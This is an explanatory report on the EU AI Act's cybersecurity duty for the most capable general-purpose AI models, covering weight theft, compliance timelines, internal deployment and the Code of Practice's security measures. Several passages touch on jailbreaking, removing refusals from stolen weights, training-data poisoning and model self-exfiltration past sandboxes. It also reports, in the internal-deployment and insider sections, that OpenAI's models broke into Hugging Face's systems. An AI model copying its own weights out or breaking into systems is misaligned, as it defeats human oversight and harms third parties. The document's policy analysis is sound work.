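# The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty for the most capable AI models, and who checks compliance

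## Which models and companies does the duty concern, and why protect model weights?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath such products, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many kinds of software. The most capable of these models carry extra duties, including cybersecurity, because they could cause large-scale harm. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market (the "provider") must give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of protection. According to the European Commission's explanatory *Recital 114*, this applies whether the provider offers the model on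 its own or inside a system or product.

### What a thief gets with the weights

An AI model of this kind consists of a structure, called the architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the output. To answer a question later, a computer performs a long series of multiplications and additions with the trained weights. It no longer needs the training data or the thousands of chips used for training.

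Whoever copies the weights therefore has the whole model. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, explained why this matters in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how developers could prevent such theft. Producing weights takes computing power, data and years of research, which are the expensive parts of AI development. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The architecture is a small amount of information that many engineers have to know, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. A well-funded group could obtain both without much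 difficulty, although weights that fill terabytes of storage require specialised servers.

Many of the developer's safeguards run on its own computers and are not part of the weights. Ordinary users reach a commercial model through a website or a programming interface, so every request passes through those computers, where the developer can block a request for help with a weapon, keep logs, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. A thief who runs a copy on other machines avoids all of this, and RAND concluded that abuse of a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and a stolen copy will still refuse them at first, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

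The developer also cannot take back a stolen copy. RAND cited press reports that a Meta language model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, and regarded at least one of these leaks as the permanent loss of a leading model.

Developers have other secrets worth stealing, notably the techniques that make training more efficient, but weights are easier to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, describes know-how as scattered across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of staff, so it can leak in a conversation. Weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a few secured servers. Their large size makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or stop, and most people who use a model need only its answers, not access to the weights. For the same reasons, an outside reviewer can check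 where the copies are, who can read them and how much data can leave. Stolen weights can still reveal some of the techniques that went into them.

All this applies only to weights that the provider keeps private. Some companies publish theirs, and RAND notes that securing particular copies then has no value. RAND also describes a lively debate about how strongly different models need protection, and whether some need it at all. The Act settles part of that debate by attaching the duty to one class of models.

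### When a model counts as having systemic risk

The duty applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

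Only a general-purpose model can be classed as posing systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The threshold corresponds roughly to a model with one billion parameters and a large training dataset. It is only indicative, so the definition can exclude a narrow model above the threshold or include a versatile one below it.

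The European Commission's *Article 51*, which carries the text in force after the 2026 amendments, classes a model as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Commission reads as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is that the Commission decides the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities.

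Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, unless the provider shows otherwise. This threshold is a hundred times the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. Companies can count operations in advance, which is an advantage of this measure, because they have to reserve the chips. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before a large training run begins. They must include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, unless that data is publicly accessible.

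A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a model that took 10^25 operations to train could be matched two years later with about an eighth as many, well below the threshold. Article 51 addresses this by requiring the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

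The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to the Commission, it can support this with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, but generally cannot rely on its own safeguards, because the model is assessed as if it had none. Good cybersecurity therefore generally does not exempt a provider from the cybersecurity duty. The duties apply unless and until the Commission accepts the provider's argument.

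If a model is below the threshold, its provider need not notify the Commission, and the extra duties do not apply unless the Commission designates the model. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It can also designate a model if the provider should have notified it about the model and did not. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, and the Commission has said that a model's autonomy and its use of software tools can be decisive. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

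In practice, the 10^25 threshold probably determines which models are covered in most cases. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had lowered the priority of further rules on the designation criteria for the year. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public as of December 2026, so outsiders have to infer which models qualify.

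### The companies and the authorities

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the rules cover providers outside the EU that place models on the EU market, whether through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an application. Using a model internally can also count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for other people. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

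A company that adapts somebody else's model usually does not become its provider. The Commission considers it one only if it changes the model significantly, and the suggested yardstick is whether the adaptation used more than a third of the original training compute. Few companies currently use that much, so the duty to protect the weights of the most capable models falls on a small number of original developers.

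The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies that the model rules would affect. The first four are based in California and Mistral is based in Paris. Borak (2026), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as preparing for enforcement.

The duty is also relevant to Chinese developers. The AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, checked whether providers had published the training data summaries that the Act requires, and found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax of Shanghai. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) singled out Moonshot, a Beijing company whose Kimi K3 model had drawn comparisons with the larger American models. The summaries don't concern cybersecurity, but a provider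 that ignores a duty anyone can check online may be no more careful about its cybersecurity duty, which outsiders can't check.

Mistral is the only company named here with its headquarters in the EU, while the public bodies that may help check compliance are all European.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission describes it as the foundation of a single system of AI governance in the EU. The office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

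ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, gives technical advice and support to EU institutions and member states. Member states have their own cybersecurity authorities, such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI. National authorities supervise companies in important sectors under NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity.

### The timetable

The duties for general-purpose models, including cybersecurity, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers already had to comply and the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained formal powers to request information, impose fines and, as the most severe measure, take a model off the market. It still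 treats dialogue as the first tool and reserves these powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

A few days before that date, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the AI Omnibus. The law is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

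The Omnibus amended parts of Article 113, which contains the Act's starting dates, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Their chapter still applies from 2 August 2025, according to the amended version in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The general starting date, which also applies to the article on fines for their providers, is still 2 August 2026.

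Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus did not change the relevant paragraph of this article either. The later deadline can also apply to newer products, because the Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large initial training run as one model, whatever name the provider sells it under. A product launched in late 2026 can therefore still qualify if an earlier version from the same run was on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

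The Commission acknowledges this, and adds that telling whether a release is a new model may require unpublished details of the training process. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to determine which of their models are already subject to enforcement and to document how they decided. Outsiders cannot see this analysis, so until August 2027 they cannot always tell whether the cybersecurity duty already binds the provider of a particular model.

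## What does the Act mean by an "adequate" level of cybersecurity?

Article 55 of the Act places four duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and, under paragraph 1(d), "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* does not define "adequate", list security measures or describe the attackers that providers must defend against.

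### The wording of Article 55

A provider has to ensure an adequate level of protection, but it doesn't have to guarantee that nobody will ever steal the model. A strong enough attacker can defeat adequate protection, so a theft would not by itself prove that the provider had breached its duty. A provider with poor defences could be in breach even if it has never lost any weights. In both cases the AI Office would have to assess the defences.

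The AI Act does not define "cybersecurity" either, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points to the definition in the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. That definition covers all activities necessary to protect network and information systems, their users and other people affected by cyber threats. Under that Act, threats include accidents, such as an employee's mistake, as well as attacks.

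A developer usually holds many versions of a model, including intermediate copies saved during training, versions adapted to particular tasks and sometimes compressed versions that need less computing power to run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count all of these as one model, so on that reading the duty to protect the model covers every copy, not only the version on sale. This matters for security because a compressed version is a smaller file and so easier to steal.

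The Act does not explain "physical infrastructure". The term most naturally means the machines that store and run the model and the buildings that house them. Many developers rent this equipment from cloud companies. Article 55 refers to the model's infrastructure, whoever owns it, so a provider probably cannot avoid the duty by renting.

Article 55 expressly requires providers to test the model, but not the defences around it. Point (a) requires them to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including through adversarial testing, in which testers act as attackers. Nolte and colleagues explain that for an AI model this means trying to provoke harmful behaviour with carefully chosen inputs, whereas traditional cybersecurity testers attack whole systems or networks. Point (d) does not mention attempts to break into the servers that hold the model's weights, though a provider might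 struggle to show that its protection is adequate without such a test.

Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard. This is a European technical standard, and providers that follow it are presumed to comply. A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

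### What recital 115 adds

Most of the Act's detail on protecting these models is in *Recital 115*, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for its articles. It lists threats that providers should "duly consider". One is accidental leakage, for instance when an engineer copies weights to a storage service that outsiders can read. Another is unauthorised release, which could include an employee with legitimate access publishing the weights. The recital also lists cyberattacks, unauthorised access, model theft and the circumvention of safety measures.

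Nolte and colleagues interpret the last of these as including jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model gives an answer it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak works through the ordinary chat window and needs no access to the weights. The recital's sense of cybersecurity is therefore broader than preventing theft, and a provider with perfectly secured weights could still fall short. The recital does not mention a model that copies its own weights to an outside computer, although "unauthorised access" or "unauthorised releases" might cover it.

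The recital lists model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as assets to secure. Article 55 does not mention weights, so their inclusion here is the clearest sign that lawmakers meant the duty to cover them. The list also includes algorithms, so the duty covers at least some of the know-how that RAND found harder to guard than weights. The recital says that operational security, cybersecurity policies, established technical solutions, and controls on digital and physical access "could" help protect these assets. These measures should suit the circumstances and the risks involved.

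Nolte and colleagues write that recitals are not strictly binding, but that the Court of Justice of the European Union has treated them as highly authoritative. They expect courts to start from the recitals when first interpreting these rules. So a provider without a written cybersecurity policy would not break the law merely by departing from recital 115, but the AI Office could cite the missing policy as evidence that the protection was inadequate under Article 55.

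On timing, the recital calls for protection of the model and its physical infrastructure, "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". "If appropriate" could qualify either the infrastructure or the lifecycle, but the lifecycle is more plausible because Article 55 protects the infrastructure without any such condition. The phrase makes obvious sense at the end of the lifecycle, if the provider publishes the weights. A provider could also invoke it at the beginning, by arguing that a partly trained model needs less protection.

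### Is "adequate" a lower standard than "appropriate"?

Article 15 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues considered whether "adequate", the word used in Article 55, sets a lower standard.

In everyday English, "adequate" might set a lower standard than "appropriate". Some dictionaries define something as adequate if it is good enough for a purpose, and appropriate if it is right for a particular situation. Lawmakers may have asked only for a minimum because people use a general-purpose model in many settings, which makes its cybersecurity risks harder to identify than those of a system with one purpose. This reason is less convincing for theft of the model's weights, because the thief takes the same file however customers use the model.

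There is better evidence that "adequate" and "appropriate" mean the same thing. Recital 115 uses both in one sentence, which calls for "adequate" solutions that are "appropriate" to the circumstances and risks. Many official translations use the same word in both articles: *approprié* in French, *angemessen* in German, *adecuado* in Spanish and *adeguato* in Italian. All language versions of an EU law have equal force, so a distinction missing from many of them is a poor basis for a lower standard. Nolte and colleagues leave the question open and want technical standards to settle it.

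If the standard is the same, Article 15 gives some idea of what "adequate" means. It requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", almost the same words as in recital 115. Nolte and colleagues read this as acknowledging that complex models cannot resist every attack, since nobody can foresee all attacks and attackers adapt to each defence. The provider of a high-risk system must take into account the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The Act is stricter about unintentional errors, where a system must be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because providers have more control over their own faults than over other people's attacks.

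The comparison is limited because the tests of state of the art and acceptable remaining risk come from Articles 8 and 9, which apply to high-risk systems and not to general-purpose models as such. There is also no enforcement practice to learn from, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

Article 15 also deals mainly with attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, for instance by corrupting the training data. It does cover attacks that extract confidential information about the model, but copying the weights from a server doesn't alter how the original works.

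Nolte and colleagues point out another gap in Article 15, which requires technical solutions against attackers but no organisational measures. NIS2 and the EU's data protection regulation require both. Recital 115 is closer to those laws because it includes security policies and operational security. Such measures matter for model weights because some employees need access for their jobs, and technical barriers alone may not stop one of them from misusing that access.

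The Commission's guidelines state that measures against systemic risks under Article 55 should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks". For cybersecurity, this means that protection should increase with the harm a stolen model could do. A level that was adequate for the leading models of 2024 may be too low for those of 2026.

Even so, a provider cannot tell from the Act how strong an attacker it must be able to stop. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) found that the Act devotes relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the Code of Practice demands extensive cybersecurity measures. Scholarly guidance is also at an early stage, as the Cambridge Commentary, a reference work on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, appeared only in April 2026. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing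 the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. The commentary aims to set out the strongest arguments on each side.

### Does the duty apply before release?

Developers often hold the weights of a new model for months before they sell access to it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). The weights of an unreleased model are a prime target for theft because the model may be more capable than any a thief could buy access to.

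Suppose a company's main training run for a new model lasts from January to June. Staff use the model from July, and it goes on sale in the EU in December. If somebody steals the weights in August, it is unclear whether the company already had a duty to protect them.

On a strict reading, the duty begins in December. By definition, a provider places its model on the market, meaning it makes the model available in the EU for the first time. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before that point. Under Recital 97, the duties for model providers should apply "once" the models are on the market.

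In a 2026 Huxiu article on unreleased AI models and the law, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, Zhang Ying reads the Act's definitions together and concludes that the duties, including cybersecurity, apply only once a model is on the market. Zhang sees this as a structural gap in a law designed around finished models.

The Commission's guidelines support an earlier date. They place the start of a model's lifecycle at the beginning of the large initial training run, which is January in the example. They also say that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55 continuously throughout that lifecycle, which includes development before release. The guidelines say the documentation duty applies to each model "placed on the market", but omit those words when discussing systemic risks.

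Parts of the Act itself support the same conclusion. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Under Article 52, the company in the example would have to notify the Commission around January, once it knew that training would exceed the threshold. It would be odd for the Commission to learn of a model with systemic risk almost a year before anyone had to protect it. A defender of the strict reading could reply that the duty to notify doesn't imply a duty to protect the model, and that early notice gives the Commission time to prepare.

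Several commentators follow the Commission. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes the obligations as applying throughout the lifecycle, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says they start with the initial training run. The law firm Freshfields writes that providers "must" ensure cybersecurity along the entire lifecycle, which is firmer than the recital's "should" and "if appropriate". But these texts mostly explain the guidelines, so they add little independent support.

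The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the guidelines do show how the Commission intends to enforce the law. Their weakness is that their discussion of the lifecycle does not explain how duties can apply to a model that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model still excludes. That definition is part of a binding article, while the reference to the entire lifecycle comes from a recital.

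A possible middle position is that once the company launches its model in December, the AI Office could examine how it had protected the weights since January, because the lifecycle of a model on the market includes its training. That examination would cover the August theft. But if the theft led the company to cancel the launch, the model would never reach the market and the duty might never arise. A company could then avoid responsibility under Article 55 for the most damaging kind of failure.

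The dispute does not affect every unreleased version, because the Commission treats an unreleased update as part of a model already on sale if both come from the same training run. The uncertainty is greatest for a new training run that has not yet led to any release. The weights from such a run may also be the most valuable that the company has.

### A model used only inside the company

The hardest case is a model that a developer uses in-house and never sells. Pistillo calls this internal deployment and describes uses in human resources, legal work and research, including the design of the next model. He thinks it is still an open question whether the Act applies.

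The Act treats AI systems and AI models differently. A company can put an AI system into service for its own use, without selling it to anyone. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore argues that the Act can apply to a system as soon as its developer releases it internally, but is uncertain whether the same holds for general-purpose models. The duties for those models depend on placing them on the market, and the Act has no equivalent step of putting a model into service.

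*Recital 97* could close this gap. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. An internal coding assistant could meet this description. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also denies this exemption to models with systemic risk.

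This makes a reasonable case for covering internal models, but much of it rests on a recital. A court could decide that the recital only removes an exemption for models already on the market and cannot bring other models into the Act. A US company whose staff used the model only in California could also argue that it had not put a system into service, since doing so for one's own use means use in the EU.

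Pistillo also examines two exemptions that a company might claim. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that also drafts contracts or answers personnel questions would not seem to qualify, but one that only helps to design its successor might. Article 2(8) exempts work before release. Apollo Research has published two versions of its summary of this exemption. One gives experimentation and planning as examples of activities that do not trigger the Act by themselves. The other also places training before deployment outside the Act, which conflicts with the Commission's view of the lifecycle.

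As Pistillo notes, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their most capable models. The EU AI Act has no comparable explicit requirement.

The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role, and warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts models kept in-house. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require reports of future ones. Article 55 places both the reporting duty and the cybersecurity duty on the same providers, so similar doubts could arise about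 cybersecurity. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU maintains its rules already give regulators the necessary tools, but that legal experts question how far those powers extend.

For now, the uncertainty matters most for companies that have not signed the Code of Practice. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes the Code as requiring adequate cybersecurity throughout a model's lifecycle, without the recital's qualifier "if appropriate".

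## What security measures have signatories of the Code of Practice promised?

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025, is much more specific than Article 55. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. In Commitment 6 of that chapter, which covers cybersecurity, signatories promise to protect their models and physical infrastructure "along the entire model lifecycle", so they can hardly argue that protection need only start at release.

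### What a signature is worth in law

*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the AI Omnibus left Article 55(2) unchanged. Providers can therefore still rely on a code of practice until the EU has a harmonised standard, but only the standard will give them a presumption of compliance. According to the Code's list of objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" (full text reproduced on an unofficial website by Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025). In principle, the AI Office could find that a signatory's protection was inadequate even though it had carried out every listed measure, for instance because attackers had learned to defeat one of them.

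The main benefit of signing is simpler supervision. The European Commission says it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, which should reduce paperwork and make supervision more predictable. It also maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. On that view, a signatory that skips a promised measure does not automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest way to show compliance. For a year, until enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

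The Act does not describe the "alternative adequate means of compliance" that providers outside the Code must show. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the UK-based research organisation GovAI, notes that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses these providers' approaches. A provider outside the Code does not have to keep a register of every copy of its weights, as signatories promise to do, but it should expect to explain how else it knows where the copies are.

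The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The AI Office and the Board used to make such assessments together, but the AI Omnibus changed this. According to Osborne Clarke's copy, the Commission now makes them and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The AI Office has said it will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027.

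### Who has signed

Euronews (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026. In September 2026, its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Eight lesser-known names, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, had been removed, but no leading developers, and one name, AI Studio Delta, had been added. The page gives no reason for the removals.

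The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies have promised to protect their models' weights. The Act allows a provider without a systemic-risk model to commit only to the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, and most of the 21 signatories are not known for frontier models. For cybersecurity, only the signatures of the few companies whose models exceed the computing threshold matter.

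xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the decision the day before the first list came out. xAI has therefore made the same security promises as OpenAI or Google, but must demonstrate by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. According to Euronews, it argued that the Code would hold back innovation and said Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not signatories either. All four companies have published the weights of major models, and guarding weights that anyone can download is pointless. But a company that publishes one model may keep the next one private, and it would then have to satisfy the Commission about that model without relying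 on the Code.

Signing does not prove that a company has put the measures in place. OpenAI has described how its safety and security work fits the Code, but this is the company's own account, which *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported two days before enforcement began.

### Ordinary network security

Under Commitment 6, a signatory sets a Security Goal, its own statement of which attackers it intends to stop. It then implements measures that meet this goal, including those in Appendix 4 of the chapter. The appendix lists objectives, each with one or more techniques for achieving it. Its first four parts contain 18 objectives, and the fifth covers tests of whether the defences work.

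Appendix 4.1 covers the company's whole network, because an attacker who wants the weights may start with an ordinary employee's laptop. Signatories promise to prevent unauthorised access to the network, mainly by controlling accounts and devices. They must restrict staff from sharing either, and require strong passwords and multi-factor authentication, which means a second proof of identity such as a physical security key. Each device must identify itself through a technical standard called 802.1X before it can connect. Wireless networks need the same protection as wired ones, and visitors get a separate network. The appendix also lists "zero trust architecture", in which the company's systems check every request for access, even those from inside the office.

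The other three objectives in this part are just as conventional. Signatories promise to filter emails for suspicious links and attachments, to reduce the risk that somebody tricks an employee into handing over a password. They also promise to set rules for USB sticks and other removable media, which can carry malicious software in and data out, and to install software updates regularly, because attackers often exploit flaws for which a fix already exists. A bank or hospital would be expected to do much the same, but an AI company that neglected these measures would give attackers an easy way around the more specialised ones.

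### Protecting every copy of the weights

Appendix 4.2 protects "unreleased model parameters", which most naturally means weights that the company has not published for download. That would include the weights of a commercial model that millions of people use through a website, since Commitment 6 applies until the weights are publicly available or the company has securely deleted them. For the same reason, a company must keep protecting a model it has withdrawn from sale but still stores.

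The first objective is to account for every copy of a model's weights, so signatories have promised to keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where they store weights. A developer may have hundreds of copies, many of them on the servers that answer customers' requests, and it cannot protect copies it has lost track of. The registry would also help investigators determine which copies an attacker could have reached in a break-in.

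Signatories also promise to prevent unauthorised copying of weights by controlling access to every device that holds them and setting up an alert for copying to any device the company does not administer, such as an employee's own computer.

Signatories promise to encrypt model weights in storage and during transfer, so that only someone with the right key can read them. The encryption must provide at least 256-bit security, which corresponds to 2^256 possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys every second would need more than 10^51 years to try half of them. A thief would therefore try to steal the key instead, and the appendix requires signatories to store keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to prevent them from being copied.

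Ordinary methods can't calculate with encrypted weights, so a server has to decrypt them before the model can answer a question. Signatories promise to decrypt weights only for legitimate use and only in non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so no readable copy should remain on a disk.

The weights are still exposed while they are in that memory, because an administrator with full control of the machine can normally read it. Confidential computing addresses this weakness by having the processor set aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that other software on the machine cannot read. Before the key is released, the hardware provides a signed statement of which software is running inside the sealed area. This process, called attestation, lets the developer refuse the key to a machine that somebody has tampered with. Confidential computing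 is particularly useful to developers that rent servers, who no longer have to trust all of the cloud company's administrators. It is probably the most demanding technique in the appendix, and signatories promise it only "as appropriate".

The last objective in this part is physical security. Signatories promise to admit only the staff they need to data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and to inspect these sites regularly for unauthorised people or devices. An intruder who attaches equipment to a server may be able to bypass defences that work well against attacks over the internet.

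### Limiting what people and programs can reach

Some people and programs need to use the model's weights. Researchers use them to test new versions, and the software behind a chatbot uses them to run the model for each customer. Appendix 4.3 covers the interfaces through which these people and programs access the weights.

Signatories promise to give access only to the people and software that need it, to enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and to review who has access at least every six months. An engineer who changes teams the day after a review could keep unnecessary access for almost six months, unless the company also removes access when people change roles.

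Signatories have promised to have a security team review the interface software for flaws and leaks, or to have automated tools check its code to at least the highest standard they use for other sensitive code. They may rely on automated tools alone.

To make the weights harder to steal, signatories have promised to harden the interfaces, for example by limiting how much data can leave in a given time. This works because an answer of several pages takes up only a few kilobytes, while the weights of a large model can fill a terabyte or more. A thief could copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but would need more than 11 days at one megabyte a second and about three years at ten kilobytes a second. The Code does not set a limit, so the protection depends on the one each company chooses. A low limit is also hard to impose on every connection, because developers have legitimate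 reasons to move whole models between machines.

So a few employees will always need access without such restrictions. Signatories promise to limit their number, which reduces both the risk from a disloyal employee and the number of accounts worth stealing. The Code does not set a maximum here either.

### Employees and models as insiders

Appendix 4.4 covers people who already have access or try to get it by taking a job at the company. Signatories carry out background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably gain that ability. The checks also cover people who run the access-control systems, since they could grant access to themselves or others. Signatories also train staff to recognise and report signs of an insider threat.

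The same appendix treats the model itself as a possible insider. Developers increasingly let models write and run programs on company computers, and a model with enough access might copy its own weights to an outside machine, which is called self-exfiltration. To reduce this risk, signatories run models inside sandboxes, closed-off environments where the programs a model runs should not be able to affect anything outside. One example is a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. But sandboxes can have flaws, and a model that is good at finding flaws in software is harder to contain. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

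Recital 115 leaves it unclear whether the Act itself covers self-exfiltration. The Commission presumably thinks it does, since it maintains that the Code does not extend the Act's obligations. A non-signatory could dispute that reading, but signatories have promised to address the risk either way.

The final objective concerns sabotage rather than theft. Signatories check training data for tampering, because someone who can alter the data may be able to plant hidden behaviour in the finished model.

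### How much freedom signatories keep

Only two of the promises in these four parts, the 256-bit encryption and the six-monthly check, include a number. Many others depend on words such as "strong", "regular" or "as appropriate", which two companies could interpret very differently. Translations helped clarify "adequate" in Article 55, but they can't clarify these words because the Code's only official version is in English. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, points this out beside its own AI-generated translations of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

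Measure 6.2 also lets signatories replace a listed technique with another that achieves the same objective, for instance to suit how their organisation or computer systems work. A developer whose chips do not support confidential computing could instead prevent unauthorised access to weights in use by removing all administrator accounts from the machines that run its models and allowing changes only through software that two people have approved. It would then have to justify the substitution in the Model Report, the document on risks and protections that it gives the AI Office.

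This flexibility is useful because security techniques age quickly, and a fixed list could force companies to spend money on outdated ones. The Code's introductory principles, in Zacherl's copy, encourage more efficient methods if a signatory can demonstrate equal or better security. They also state that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. The drawback is that the company is the first to judge whether its alternative is equivalent, and the AI Office has no simple way to measure the result against objectives such as "prevention of unauthorised access".

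Signatories may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. At the start of a training run, the weights are close to random numbers and worth little to a thief, but by the end they may be the company's most valuable file. A developer could therefore begin with basic access controls and add confidential computing towards the end of training. However, capabilities may improve faster than the company expected, leaving a dangerous model protected only by defences meant for a weaker one. The Code requires signatories to run lighter tests at chosen points throughout the model's lifecycle, which should reveal such a jump if the tests are frequent enough.

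### The exemption for models that lag behind open ones

A model with systemic risk is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The exemption covers all the measures described above, including the sandboxes.

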